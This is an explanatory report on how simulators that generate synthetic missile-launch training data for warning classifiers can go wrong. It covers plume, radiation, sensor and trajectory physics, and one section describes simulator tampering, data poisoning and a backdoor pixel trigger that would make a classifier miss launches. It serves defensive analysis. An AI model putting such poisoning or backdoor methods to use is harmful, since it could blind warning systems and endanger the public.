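# Integrity of the Physics Simulators That Generate Synthetic Missile-Launch Training Data

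## Why missile-warning software would be trained on simulated launches

Missile early warning means detecting a ballistic missile launch, estimating where the missile will land, and alerting the people who must respond, all within minutes. In the United States, the Space Force operates the warning satellites and many of the radars. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, judges whether North America is under attack. Computers have sorted the incoming data for decades. Some of that sorting may now pass to a classifier, which is software that has learned from examples to decide whether sensor data show a missile launch, and of what kind.

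A classifier needs examples to learn from, and nobody has examples of a nuclear missile attack. One remedy is synthetic data, which a simulator computes from physical equations, but a classifier trained on it can also learn the simulator's mistakes. Much of the subject is secret. Public documents describe the warning chain fairly well, but they cover machine learning's role in it only in patches and hardly describe the training data at all.

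### The warning chain

Satellites can detect a rocket launch because the exhaust is hot enough to stand out in infrared light against the Earth below. The first American constellation built for this, the Defense Support Program, began with a launch in 1970. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the program's last two satellites were retired in September 2026. The later Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) does the same job.

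Once the motor burns out, the bright source is gone and the missile coasts, so ground radars track it by bouncing radio waves off it. Satellites and radars rely on different physics, so one can check the other. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, calls this cross-check a fundamental feature of the design. In the sequence it describes, satellites detect a launch shortly after it happens, coastal radars detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and northern radars detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, though a submarine-launched missile can take less.

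In 1980, duty officers at four command posts then reviewed doubtful detections in a "missile display conference." If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have added the President, but none had ever been held. The senators counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and another 78 over detections that might have threatened North America. Four events in 1979 and 1980 led to threat assessment conferences.

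The procedures have surely changed since then, but the division of labour looks similar. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes present-day warning as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the data. *First Warning*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of the Iranian attack on Israel in April 2024, describes alarms sounding and Space Force operators working out trajectories and likely impact areas within minutes or seconds.

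The chain can miss an attack, by overlooking a real launch or classifying it as harmless, or give a false warning, by reporting an attack when there was only a harmless event or no event at all. Making the sensors or the software more sensitive reduces misses but adds false warnings, and making them less sensitive does the reverse. Hart and Goldwater called the balance "a continuing problem".

### What the archive of real launches lacks

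Most classifiers come from supervised training. Developers collect examples and attach the right answer, or label, to each: "missile launch", say, or "forest fire". They run the examples through software whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. A formula called the loss measures how far each output lies from its label, and the training procedure shifts the weights a little in whatever direction makes the loss smaller. Over many rounds it searches for weights *w* that minimise the average

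(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>),

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th of *n* examples, *y*<sub>i</sub> its label, *f*<sub>w</sub> the classifier and ℓ the loss. Only the *n* examples enter that sum. A type of launch that is missing from them has no influence on the weights, and the classifier's answer when it finally meets one is extrapolation.

Harmless events are plentiful. Fires, volcanoes and sunlight glinting off cloud or water all produce infrared signals. Albon notes that the Defense Support Program's sensors registered forest fires and eruptions well enough that people also used them to detect those events. Space rockets lift off several times a week around the world. The United States test-fires its own missiles and watches other countries test theirs. Measurements of real events like these are live data, and warning crews have long relied on them.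 In 1980, satellites flagged a launch by comparing its infrared signature with signatures on file from Soviet missiles.

Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying organisation, reports more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That implies five or six real events a month, which is fewer than the number of space launches worldwide, so either "real event" has a narrow meaning here or the ratio is rough. Even a rough ratio shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of warning software. Software that always output "no launch" would be right in 1,200 cases out of 1,201, or 99.9%, but would miss every missile. At the same ratio, a hypothetical classifier that caught 99% of real events and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless ones would raise about twelve false alerts for each true one.

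Foreign missile attacks used to be rare, but at regional range they no longer are. "There's a lot of people launching missiles lately," one Space Force officer says in Grim (2025), *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*. The Defense Support Program tracked Iraqi missiles in 1991. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic and 30 cruise missiles at Israel, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome*. In the same article, Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess recalls that a decade earlier the warning system was meant for "tens" of missiles at a time. Iran attacked again in October, and one crew helped track nearly 200 missiles, according to Ayre (2026), *Seconds Matter*, an official Space Force profile. Between the two attacks, the Space Force used lessons from April to write new exercises for its crews and upgrade its software, according to Air & Space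 Forces Magazine's *'Even Better'*.

Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel again in 2025, and Russia has fired many at Ukraine, so a developer with the right clearances may have hundreds of combat launches of regional ballistic missiles to train on, perhaps many hundreds. How much of that data the Space Force has kept and labelled for training is not public. A few countries fired most of these missiles, and launches in the same barrage tend to share missile types, launch areas and weather, so a hundred of them are less useful for training a classifier than a hundred unrelated launches would be. There are no examples of a large attack with intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles. Test launches provide some of the missing data, since a missile's motor burns in much the same way whatever the missile is carrying. But a test usually involves one missile or a few, often from a familiar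 site, and it cannot show what a sensor would record with hundreds of plumes in view at once. Tests also provide no data on a missile that its owner has yet to fly.

The shortage affects testing as much as training. By a standard statistical rule, a tester who wants 95% confidence that a classifier misses fewer than one launch in a thousand needs roughly 3,000 independent launches without a miss. No archive contains even one launch from an intercontinental attack. A simulator can produce 3,000 launches in an afternoon, each computed from a threat representation, the description of a foreign missile supplied by intelligence analysts. But if those launches share a wrong assumption, they are not independent evidence, and a perfect score on them does little to test that assumption.

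### What officials and researchers have said in public

The best-documented use of machine learning in American missile warning relies on real data rather than synthetic data. Northrop Grumman developed a program called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning to weed out false detections from SBIRS, and C4ISRNET describes it as trained on real-world data. John Stengel, who runs the business concerned, told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks and that the software helps the human analyst. Reim's article, *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, gives the claimed benefit in its title. An 80% reduction in the ratio above would leave about 240 false alarms per real event. Reim also reports a plan to begin operational use in 2025, but does not confirm that it began. Real data suits this task because a filter for false tracks learns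 mainly what false tracks look like, and the Space Force collects thousands of those a month.

Statements about the wider system are vaguer. In September 2025 the Space Force accepted new ground-processing software for its infrared satellites. U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* describes the software as "more automated", which could mean hand-written rules or trained classifiers. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, an official profile from 2026, credits an operator with beating an automated task in missile event reporting every time, which at least shows that people and automation work on the same job. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports, only in general terms, that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, spoke in August 2026 of integrating artificial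 intelligence as part of a broad nuclear modernisation.

The most specific official document is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Bids are due on 24 September 2026. DIU wants software that fuses satellite, radar, video and intelligence data into alerts with confidence scores, and shows them within five seconds of the data's arrival. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) connects the project to the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where operators have had to ration scarce interceptors quickly. The alerts may go to an analyst who acts on each one, a supervisor who can step in, or an automated workflow.

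DIU lists the ability to "generate or use synthetic data" for evaluating present and future threat scenarios as a "differentiator", a feature that helps a bid but is not compulsory. Evaluating scenarios is different from training a classifier, though a company that can do one can usually do the other. Bidders must document their training and test data, and the procedures that generated them, so that the government can evaluate them. A proven ability to validate performance on representative operational test cases is another differentiator, not a requirement.

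Researchers write more openly about using synthetic infrared images, though mostly of targets other than missiles in flight. *Generating synthetic IR imagery to train modern deep learning detection and recognition* (2023), which describes joint work by the US Army's aviation and missile research centre and Lockheed Martin, states that adequate infrared training data is not available, especially for military applications. *Deep learning for automatic target recognition* (Westlake, Volonakis and colleagues, 2020), which used infrared images of ships, notes that developers turn to synthetic environments because data is sensitive, which leaves open whether their results hold outside those environments.

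*Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) describes further training a widely used object detector on real infrared images of vehicles and synthetic ones from a video-game engine. The synthetic images improved detection of vehicles at angles missing from the training set by 4.6%, to a score of 94.6% on a standard measure. The researchers then mapped which parts of an image most influenced the detector's decisions, edited the synthetic vehicles accordingly, and gained another 1.5%. Some of those edits made parts of the vehicles less realistic, which suggests that synthetic data shouldn't be judged by its realism alone. However, vehicles in a game engine differ greatly from rocket exhaust seen from orbit.

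An undated award abstract reposted by Inknowvation describes a project closer to missile warning. Toyon Research Corporation and the Air Force Institute of Technology proposed using a simulator called ASSET to imitate sensors like those in the low-orbit constellation that the Space Development Agency, a Pentagon body, is building to track missiles, including hypersonic ones. According to the abstract, new threats are hard to pick out because backgrounds are cluttered and the satellite is moving. The abstract is evidence that simulators of missile-tracking sensors exist and that the government pays for work with them.

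The public record contains little beyond these statements, and none of them establishes that a missile-warning classifier now in operational use was trained on synthetic launches, which simulator generated them, or what share of the training data they made up. The shortage of attack examples, practice in neighbouring military fields and what DIU is seeking to buy make it reasonable to infer that such training happens or soon will, but they do not confirm it.

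### Miscalibration, tampering, poisoning and backdoors

If a simulator does supply training examples, they can be wrong by accident or by design. The illustrations here are invented.

Miscalibration is an unintended error in a simulator's parameters or equations that makes its output less accurate. For example, if a developer enters an exhaust temperature that is slightly too high, every synthetic plume will be a little too bright, and a real, dimmer plume may fall below the threshold of a classifier trained on them. Tampering is the deliberate alteration of a simulator's code, inputs or outputs. If an insider raised the temperature by the same amount on purpose, the images would be identical, so nobody could tell from the images alone whether the error was deliberate.

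Data poisoning, a broader term than simulator tampering, means manipulating the data used to train, validate or test a classifier so that it behaves wrongly. It can leave the simulator untouched, as when someone relabels a batch of correctly computed launches as forest fires. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in trained software that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. For example, a classifier might recognise launches correctly in every ordinary test but output "no launch" whenever a particular pattern of pixels appears in a corner of the image. Tampering with a simulator is one way to poison data, and poisoning data is one way to plant a backdoor. Miscalibration involves no attacker but can harm the classifier's accuracy to a similar degree.

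### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a test attack scenario slipped from a test computer into NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 simulated submarine-launched missiles as if they were real. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a declassified file, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memorandum explaining the episode to President Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was spurious, and they began alerting others. Air-defence fighters scrambled and the national airborne command post took off. But other command posts received data directly from the satellites and radars, and within a minute officers there saw that the sensors were working properly and showed no attack. A threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in under six minutes. The Pentagon later banned connecting the test computer to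 the main system without advance coordination and warning.

In a popular version of the 1979 false alarm, a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The Union of Concerned Scientists repeats this and adds that nuclear bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated. He had reason to reassure the President, but he was writing within two weeks of the event, and the U.S. Space Force likewise describes a planned software test on an off-line backup system. The bomber crews may belong to a different false alarm, in June 1980, when a faulty chip put random 2s into messages that should have read zero. Hart and Goldwater record that crews started their engines then, and that officers soon distrusted the numbers, partly because they followed no logical pattern; the 1979 data had been written to look like an attack.

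In 1979, simulated launches appeared on a live display, but the sensors and their direct lines still worked, so officers could check the display against accurate data. A corrupted training set poses a different risk because it affects the classifier months or years before an attack. On the day of the attack, the sensor data would be genuine, but the classifier would misread them. A second command post running the same classifier on the same satellite feed would get the same wrong answer. Radar would still provide a check unless its software had been trained on the same faulty threat representation.

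The 1979 error was also a false warning, which people could see on their screens and investigate. If a classifier had learned to ignore one kind of launch, officers would see nothing to investigate until radar detected the missiles. For intercontinental missiles, that happens several minutes into a flight of about thirty minutes.

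## How an infrared plume simulator produces a training example

An infrared plume simulator is usually a chain of programs, each taking the previous one's output as input. ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, has published details of its own chain. *Recent Advances in Research on Solid Rocket Propulsion* (Fabignon, Anthoine and colleagues, 2016) describes programs for the chemistry inside the motor, the rocket's trajectory, the exhaust flow and the infrared radiation the exhaust gives off. To turn that radiation into a satellite image, a developer also needs programs for the atmosphere, the sensor and the background. The physics in all of these programs is in textbooks, but the United States has not made public which programs its missile-warning systems use today, or with what inputs.

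This section uses the example of an imaginary solid-fuel rocket, seen from orbit as it climbs through the lower atmosphere. Any numbers given for it are invented.

### From propellant to plume

The first program takes as input the propellant's composition and the pressure in the combustion chamber. A typical solid propellant consists of an oxidiser and aluminium powder in a rubbery binder. The program calculates which molecules those ingredients would form at equilibrium, and at what temperature. The calculated products are hot gases, including water vapour, carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide, hydrogen and hydrogen chloride, plus droplets of alumina (aluminium oxide). Fabignon and colleagues note that alumina residues and smoke often make up more than 30% of the combustion products by weight.

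A trajectory program then supplies the rocket's altitude and speed, which determine the pressure, temperature and speed of the air around the exhaust. The flow program takes these air conditions as inputs, divides the space behind the nozzle into small cells, and solves the Navier–Stokes equations, which express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in a fluid. It must model chemistry at the same time, because unburnt hydrogen and carbon monoxide in the exhaust burn when they mix with air. This afterburning reheats the plume. ONERA's version follows 12 chemical species through 17 combustion reactions and tracks the alumina droplets as the gas drags them along. The output is a map of temperature, pressure, gas concentrations and particles throughout the plume.

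Real plumes flicker because the flow is turbulent. *Survey of CO2 radiation experimental data* (2020) reproduces instantaneous infrared images of an exhaust jet alongside their time average. Flow calculations that need less computation produce only the average, so a classifier trained on their results can't learn to use flicker as a clue.

The same motor also looks different as its flight progresses. In *A Study on the Influence of Flight Parameters on Two-Phase Flow* (2025), researchers in Xi'an simulated a small standard test motor. As altitude increased, the plume expanded, afterburning moved further back, and the brightest point moved further from the nozzle and became slightly brighter. As speed increased, the plume became longer and narrower, afterburning weakened, and overall radiation fell.

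The Xi'an researchers also found that the size of the computed region and the fineness of the mesh affect the results. Other studies generally computed a region 200 nozzle diameters long and 120 across, but for one case at an altitude of 30 km, the researchers needed 625 by 153 to meet their own 1% accuracy criterion. A mesh of about 160,000 cells gave very different results from one of 240,000, while increasing the number to 350,000 changed little. An analyst who skipped these checks would still get a plausible plume and could not detect the mistake from the finished image.

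The Navier–Stokes equations treat a gas as continuous, but the upper atmosphere is too thin for that, so a program must follow sample molecules there instead. The paper puts the change at about 40 km in its introduction but accepts the continuous treatment up to 80 km in its calculations. Long-range missiles burn through that whole region and beyond it, so a simulator of their flight has to change methods partway. Choosing the altitude for the change is partly a matter of judgement.

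### How brightly the plume radiates

Each gas emits and absorbs infrared at its own wavelengths. Water vapour is strong near 2.7 micrometres (µm, millionths of a metre) and carbon dioxide near 4.3 µm, while alumina droplets emit over a broad range. For matter in thermal equilibrium, the Planck function sets the upper limit on brightness at each wavelength:

B<sub>λ</sub>(T) = (2hc² / λ⁵) × 1 / (exp(hc / λkT) − 1).

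B<sub>λ</sub> is the spectral radiance, the power that a surface emits per unit of area, solid angle and wavelength. λ is the wavelength, T the absolute temperature, h Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. For a simulated plume at 1,500 kelvin, a temperature 5% too high raises B<sub>λ</sub> by about 13% at 4.3 µm and about 19% at 2.7 µm, so the error changes the plume's infrared "colour" as well as its brightness.

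A plume is partly transparent, so its actual radiance depends on what lies along the line of sight. The radiation program steps along that line, adding what the plume emits and subtracting what it absorbs or deflects. The radiative transfer equation describes one small step:

dL<sub>λ</sub>/ds = κ<sub>λ</sub>B<sub>λ</sub>(T) − (κ<sub>λ</sub> + σ<sub>λ</sub>)L<sub>λ</sub> + (σ<sub>λ</sub>/4π) ∫ Φ<sub>λ</sub>(Ω′, Ω) L<sub>λ</sub>(Ω′) dΩ′.

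L<sub>λ</sub> is the radiance travelling along the line of sight in direction Ω, and s is the distance along that line. The absorption coefficient κ<sub>λ</sub> is the fraction of radiation that gas and particles absorb per metre. It also governs how strongly they emit, so it appears in the first term, the gain from emission. The scattering coefficient σ<sub>λ</sub> is the fraction that particles deflect per metre. The second term is the combined loss from absorption and scattering. The integral adds the radiation that particles deflect into the line of sight from every other direction Ω′. The phase function Φ<sub>λ</sub> gives the relative likelihood of each deflection.

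Without particles, and with gas at a single temperature over a thickness d, the solution is simple:

L<sub>λ</sub> = B<sub>λ</sub>(T)(1 − e<sup>−κd</sup>).

Doubling the amount of gas nearly doubles the radiance when κd is small, but adds almost nothing when κd is large, because the radiance is already close to the Planck limit. An error in the carbon dioxide concentration can therefore matter a great deal at one wavelength and hardly at all at another.

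The coefficients come mostly from laboratory measurements. A "line-by-line" program adds up thousands of individual spectral lines for each gas, which is accurate but slow, while a "narrow-band" program uses statistics for groups of neighbouring lines. For alumina, a standard calculation called Mie theory gives absorption and scattering from the droplet's size and its refractive index, which describes how the material bends and absorbs light. The measurements do not always cover the temperatures needed. For example, one ONERA program for radiation inside the motor has gas data only up to 2,900 kelvin and uses the values at that limit for anything hotter, although the chamber can reach 3,600 kelvin.

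In the United States, the Standard Plume Flowfield (SPF) code has long been used to compute the flow, and the Standard Infrared Radiation Model (SIRRM) to compute the radiation. Kutrieb (2001), in *Rocket Plume Tomography of Combustion Species*, tried to infer the conditions inside a plume from measured radiation. At the Naval Postgraduate School, he placed a hot source behind the exhaust of a small rocket motor, with a shutter between them. His spectrometer recorded the plume's emission alone while the shutter was closed, and opening it let him work out how much the plume absorbed. A program that calls SIRRM repeatedly was then supposed to recover the temperature and concentration of each gas, but his data were too poor for it to converge. Such measurements are difficult even on a test stand, so a simulator's map of a plume's interior is harder to check than the radiation coming out of it.

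Using the Planck function also means assuming that the molecules' vibrations match the temperature of the surrounding gas. Collisions keep the two matched, but at high altitude there are too few of them. *Avis de soutenance Guillaume Janodet*, a French doctoral defence notice from CentraleSupélec, describes simulations that drop this assumption for several gases. The simulations model the second stage of a Titan IIIC space launcher, and Janodet had to develop new narrow-band data for them.

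### Through the air to the sensor

The atmosphere also contains water vapour and carbon dioxide, so it absorbs at many of the wavelengths at which the plume emits. MODTRAN, an atmospheric code that the US Air Force developed with the company Spectral Sciences, takes profiles of temperature, pressure, humidity and haze, together with the viewing path. It calculates the transmittance τ(λ), the fraction of radiation that gets through at each wavelength, and the glow of the air itself. The plume's signal at the sensor is then

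E = (1/D²) ∫<sub>λ₁</sub><sup>λ₂</sup> S(λ) τ(λ) [ ∫<sub>A</sub> L<sub>λ</sub> dA ] dλ.

The inner integral sums the radiance over A, the plume's area as viewed from the sensor, to give the plume's intensity at one wavelength. S(λ) is the sensor's relative response, λ₁ and λ₂ are the limits of its wavelength band, and D is the distance. E is the power arriving per unit area, weighted by the response. Without the factor 1/D², the expression gives the apparent in-band intensity in watts per steradian.

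Averaging transmittance over the band before multiplying it by emission can give the wrong answer. Suppose the imaginary plume emits 9 units in one half of the band, where the air blocks everything, and 1 unit in the other half, where the air blocks nothing. The sensor receives 1 unit, but multiplying the total emission, 10, by the average transmittance, 50%, would give 5. Real carbon dioxide behaves a little like this, because the hot gas in the plume emits over a wider range around 4.3 µm than cool air absorbs. Much of the radiation that escapes to space therefore comes from the edges of that range. The plume also appears to brighten as the rocket climbs because less air remains above it.

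### Adding the sensor, the background and the label

The sensor program takes the arriving radiation and returns an image made of numbers. Optics blur a small source over several pixels, the detector converts radiation into electrons, and noise creeps in. Some of the noise is unavoidable because photons arrive at random, following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the electronics add more. For one pixel, the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly

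N<sub>p</sub> / √(N<sub>p</sub> + N<sub>b</sub> + r²),

where N<sub>p</sub> and N<sub>b</sub> are the numbers of electrons due to the plume and the background, and r is the electronic noise. With invented values of 400, 10,000 and 50, the ratio is about 3.5. Doubling the background reduces it to about 2.6, though the plume itself has not changed. Developers can calibrate this step against a real instrument. The American researchers behind *Generating synthetic IR imagery to train modern deep learning detection and recognition* derived their description of the sensor from measurements.

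Background scenes are harder to get right because clouds, ground and sea vary so much. Mitchell, Jellison and colleagues pointed an infrared spectrometer at gas plumes in front of sky and land, and found that the background's temperature, spectral complexity and evenness affected whether they could detect the gas. DIRSIG, a code from the Rochester Institute of Technology, builds background scenes by tracing rays through a three-dimensional landscape. SPIRITS (Spectral and In-band Radiometric Imaging of Targets and Scenes) mainly models a target's hot parts and exhaust.

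For satellites that watch for missiles, an award abstract reposted by Inknowvation names a different program, the PRA Toolkit. The abstract says the toolkit has been the industry's "gold standard" for more than two decades, but that nobody maintained it for much of that time. The claim about maintenance needs some caution, because an applicant for funding has reason to stress a gap in existing software. The abstract also points out that software aboard a new satellite has to be trained before launch, when no real data from that satellite exist.

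Some developers adjust scenes by hand to make them more useful. For *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026), researchers collected 2,000 background images from the web and used 3D graphics software to produce 20,000 synthetic scenes of drones. They added Gaussian and Poisson noise to a random subset. They also made the drones emit more strongly against darker backgrounds to keep the contrast high enough. That may be sensible for training, but it means the researchers chose the brightness instead of calculating it from physics, and the dataset will contain fewer of the faint targets that a real camera might record.

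Nobody has to label the image by hand, because the simulator's operator already knows that it contains a launch, which missile it represents and which pixels the plume covers. But an image labelled "missile type A" shows what analysts believe type A looks like. Developers must also decide how to label a launch that cloud hides completely. If they label it "missile launch", they train the classifier to detect something that isn't visible in the image. Labelling it "no launch" trains the classifier to treat cloud as evidence that there is no launch.

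*Simulated Solar Blind UV signatures of missile*, a dataset published by Aurooj and Liaquat, is an example of finished training data. The researchers had little real data, so they used 3D simulations of combat between aircraft and missiles. They trained YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, to find missiles in a sequence of images and judge whether each was approaching. The dataset is meant to help protect aircraft from short-range missiles, and it covers ultraviolet rather than infrared, in a range where the ozone layer blocks sunlight and leaves a dark background. It is not evidence of how well anyone can simulate an intercontinental launch seen from orbit.

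### How closely the codes match real plumes

The most informative published comparison, *Measurements and predictions of vacuum core infrared radiation* (Bobba, 1991), tested a combination of RAMP, which computes the flow of gas and particles, and later versions of SPF and SIRRM against measurements of a large solid-fuel motor. The motor was fired on the ground at low altitude and viewed about one nozzle diameter behind the exit. Agreement was "excellent" between 2.25 and 5.5 µm, but not between 1 and 2.25 µm, where hot particles produce most of the radiation. Bobba suspected the standard refractive-index data for alumina, which seemed to make the particles absorb, and therefore emit, too little. Good agreement at the longer wavelengths had not revealed this possible error in the particle data.

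In *Infrared signature modelling of a rocket jet plume* (2016), Rialland, Guy and colleagues used ONERA's simulation chain to compute the in-flight plume of a Black Brant, a research rocket that carries instruments to high altitude. They compared the computed plume with spectral images from a 1997 launch at White Sands, over wavelengths from about 2 to 5.3 µm, and analysed the discrepancies. Fabignon and colleagues, also at ONERA, call the result "good agreement". That description doesn't give the size of the error, which a developer of warning software would want to know for each wavelength band and altitude. ONERA also had the advantage of simulating a rocket whose design was not secret.

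Flight measurements are scarce, and ground tests can't reproduce altitude and speed together. ONERA's later SIMBA2 project came closer to flight conditions by firing a motor inside a ring of supersonic air to imitate flight at twice the speed of sound. Rialland, Langlois and colleagues (2022), in *Static versus Dynamic Plume Infrared Signature Measurements and Simulations*, describe trials with and without the moving air, using infrared cameras and a spectrometer. They chose a propellant without aluminium so that the plume would contain no alumina. This isolates errors in the gas calculation but leaves out the particles that had caused problems for Bobba.

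Mismatches can also come from using a code outside the conditions that suited it. Mizer and Armistead (2019) describe an example in *Aircraft Engine Exhaust Plume Phenomenology Modeling Improvements for Better HITL Scene Generation*. Developers put a simplified version of SPF, a missile code, into SPIRITS to simulate aircraft exhaust. It worked reasonably well for the B-52's engines within a limited range of flight conditions. By the early 1990s, its limits were clear for newer engines, which mix hot and cool streams before the exhaust leaves the nozzle. Mizer and Armistead report that a replacement agreed better with ground and flight tests.

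### Which inputs are measured, fitted or guessed

A simulator's inputs are much better known for a friendly motor on a test stand than for a foreign missile. The middle column below reflects published practice, and the last column is an inference because real threat representations are classified.

| Input | Friendly test motor | Foreign missile |
|---|---|---|
| Propellant, chamber pressure, nozzle | Manufacturer's data and direct measurement | Intelligence estimate |
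| Altitude and speed | Flight tracking | Tracking of observed tests, or a computed trajectory |
| Size of alumina droplets | Samples and optical measurements from small firings | Analogy with similar propellants |
| Reaction rates and turbulence constants | Values fitted to laboratory experiments | The same values |
| Optical data for gas and alumina | Laboratory measurements, extrapolated where they run out | The same data |
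| Weather and background | Measurements on the day | A range of plausible conditions |
| Sensor response | Calibration | Calibration, or design figures before launch |

Even measured inputs can be biased. Fabignon and colleagues describe a device that collects alumina droplets from inside a small motor. In its first trials, with particles of known size, the device caught too many large ones because vortices swept the smaller ones away from the probe. The researchers found the cause with a flow simulation and are using another to infer the original sizes, so the measured input depends partly on simulation. In a small-motor experiment, Boischot, Roblin and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of computation codes for rocket plume's infrared signature*, used the measured particle properties as inputs and reserved the infrared spectra and images for judging the output.

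Analysts do not always keep that separation. Mizer and Armistead write that their field usually assumes complete combustion and a uniform exhaust, "which is not generally the case", and that analysts then adjust a simulation until it agrees with measurements. They warn that a wrong assumption can produce the right total brightness with a distorted spectrum. Two errors may cancel in the one condition measured but add together at another altitude. A measurement that helped to set an input also can't serve as an independent test of the output.

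Each published study varies only a few inputs, so the studies don't give a single ranking of which matter most. Afterburning, chamber pressure and small changes in the oxidiser are the main factors in a summary of Niu, He and Dong, *IR Radiation Characteristics of Rocket Exhaust Plumes Under Varying Motor Operating Conditions*. In the Xi'an simulations, the radiation depends strongly on altitude and speed, and Bobba's comparison suggests that the optical properties of alumina at short wavelengths matter. For a foreign missile, the propellant and the particles are probably the weakest inputs, since they strongly affect the radiation and an outside observer can't sample them.

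### Faster substitutes for the physics

Training may require thousands of plumes, at many altitudes, speeds and viewing angles. Simulating 10,000 plumes on a single machine would take 27 years at one day each, but a week at one minute each. Better conventional software can provide much of that gain. The replacement code that Mizer and Armistead describe runs in under a minute on an ordinary computer, while similar simulations had needed a day on a supercomputer. It solves the full flow equations only in the first few metres behind the engine and a simpler version further back. *End-to-End Differentiable Model for Optimization of Rocket-Powered Vehicles Including Plume Radiant Emission*, by Mathesius, Sharpe and Hansman, proposes a fast calculation for low-altitude plumes that lets designers optimise a vehicle and its infrared emission together.

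Another approach is to train a neural network on the slow program's results and then use the network instead. Most of the published work concerns furnaces and fires, where the same radiative transfer equation applies. *Feasibility Study of CNNs and MLPs for Radiation Heat Transfer* (2025) reports a large gain in speed for hot furnace gases, with errors it describes as acceptable for industry. Tam and Yuen, in *Assessment of Radiation Solver of Fire Simulation Models Using RADNNET-ZM*, found a maximum local error below 4% against benchmark solutions. Those benchmarks are also calculations, so the 4% does not measure error relative to a real fire. If the original program has the wrong refractive index for alumina, the network will reproduce the resulting error and add its own. An error that is acceptable when calculating the heating of a furnace wall may also be too large in a narrow infrared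 band where the plume barely stands out.

In *Identification of Rocket Motor Characteristics from Infrared Emission Spectra*, Hamp, Knoetze and colleagues trained on measurements of real rocket motors instead of simulated spectra. They predicted brightness at 146 infrared wavelengths from the propellant's composition and a few design features. Their data, about 420 spectra, came from repeated firings of only 18 types of motor, so they tested each method by leaving out one type at a time. Their best method explained 83% of the variation on average for motors it had trained on, but only 63% for the ones left out. A simpler linear method explained 88% for the motors it had trained on and 46% for the others. Splitting the firings at random would have hidden most of that drop, because every motor would have appeared in both training and testing. The predictions were relatively poor for a motor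 that had no close relative among the other 17, and a foreign missile with an unfamiliar propellant would also lack a close relative in the training data.

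## How trajectory and radar simulators produce a training example

A trajectory simulator computes a missile's position and speed at each moment of its flight. Infrared and radar simulators take those results as input. Computed trajectories can also be training examples on their own, because some classifiers identify a rocket from its altitude, speed and direction alone. As with the plume programs, the United States has not disclosed which trajectory and radar simulators its missile warning uses.

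### Flight under power

A basic trajectory simulator treats the missile as a point with position **r**, velocity **v** and mass m. While the motor burns, three equations govern the flight:

d**r**/dt = **v**

d**v**/dt = (F/m)**u** − (ρC<sub>d</sub>A/2m)|**v**<sub>rel</sub>|**v**<sub>rel</sub> − μ**r**/|**r**|³

dm/dt = −F/U

The second equation adds three accelerations. The first is thrust, where F is the motor's force and **u** is its direction. The second is drag, which depends on the air's density ρ, the missile's frontal area A, a drag coefficient C<sub>d</sub> and the velocity relative to the air, **v**<sub>rel</sub>. The third is gravity, where μ is a constant for the Earth. The last equation gives how fast the missile loses mass as it burns propellant, where U is the exhaust velocity.

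The simulator calculates the forces on the missile at one instant, uses them to move it forward by a fraction of a second, and repeats. When a stage burns out, the simulator subtracts the mass of the empty stage and loads the figures for the next one. A constant thrust accelerates the missile more and more because the missile gets lighter as it burns fuel. Without drag or gravity, a burn would increase the missile's speed by U ln(m<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>1</sub>), where U is the exhaust speed relative to the missile, and m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the missile's masses before and after the burn.

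Steering enters through **u**. Long-range rockets typically rise vertically, tip over slightly, and then keep the thrust pointing along the direction of travel while gravity bends the path towards the horizontal. Above the atmosphere they can turn more freely to reach the required final angle. Foreign observers can track the path but can't read the steering program, so a developer has to supply one. *Launch Operations for Direct Ascent Trajectory and Re-entry vehicles* (López García, 2026), a master's thesis written at the aerospace company GMV, uses generic steering profiles for ballistic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and space launchers, though López García acknowledges that a specific missile would need its own. The thesis also lets long-range missiles change their thrust direction instantly once they leave the atmosphere, and caps acceleration at a compromise between what theory allows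 and what observers have typically seen.

### From burnout to impact

After burnout the thrust term disappears, and above the atmosphere drag does too. The missile then follows part of an ellipse around the Earth's centre, so its speed and angle at burnout largely determine where it lands.

The missile manufacturer Convair (1958) calculated how far the landing point moves when the launch speed is slightly wrong and the angle is right. The report assumed a round, non-rotating Earth with no air, and a missile that starts at full speed from the surface. Under those assumptions the range is Rφ, where R is the Earth's radius and the angle φ comes from

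tan(φ/2) = Q sin γ cos γ / (1 − Q cos² γ), with Q = v²R/μ.

Here v is the speed at burnout and γ the angle above the horizontal.

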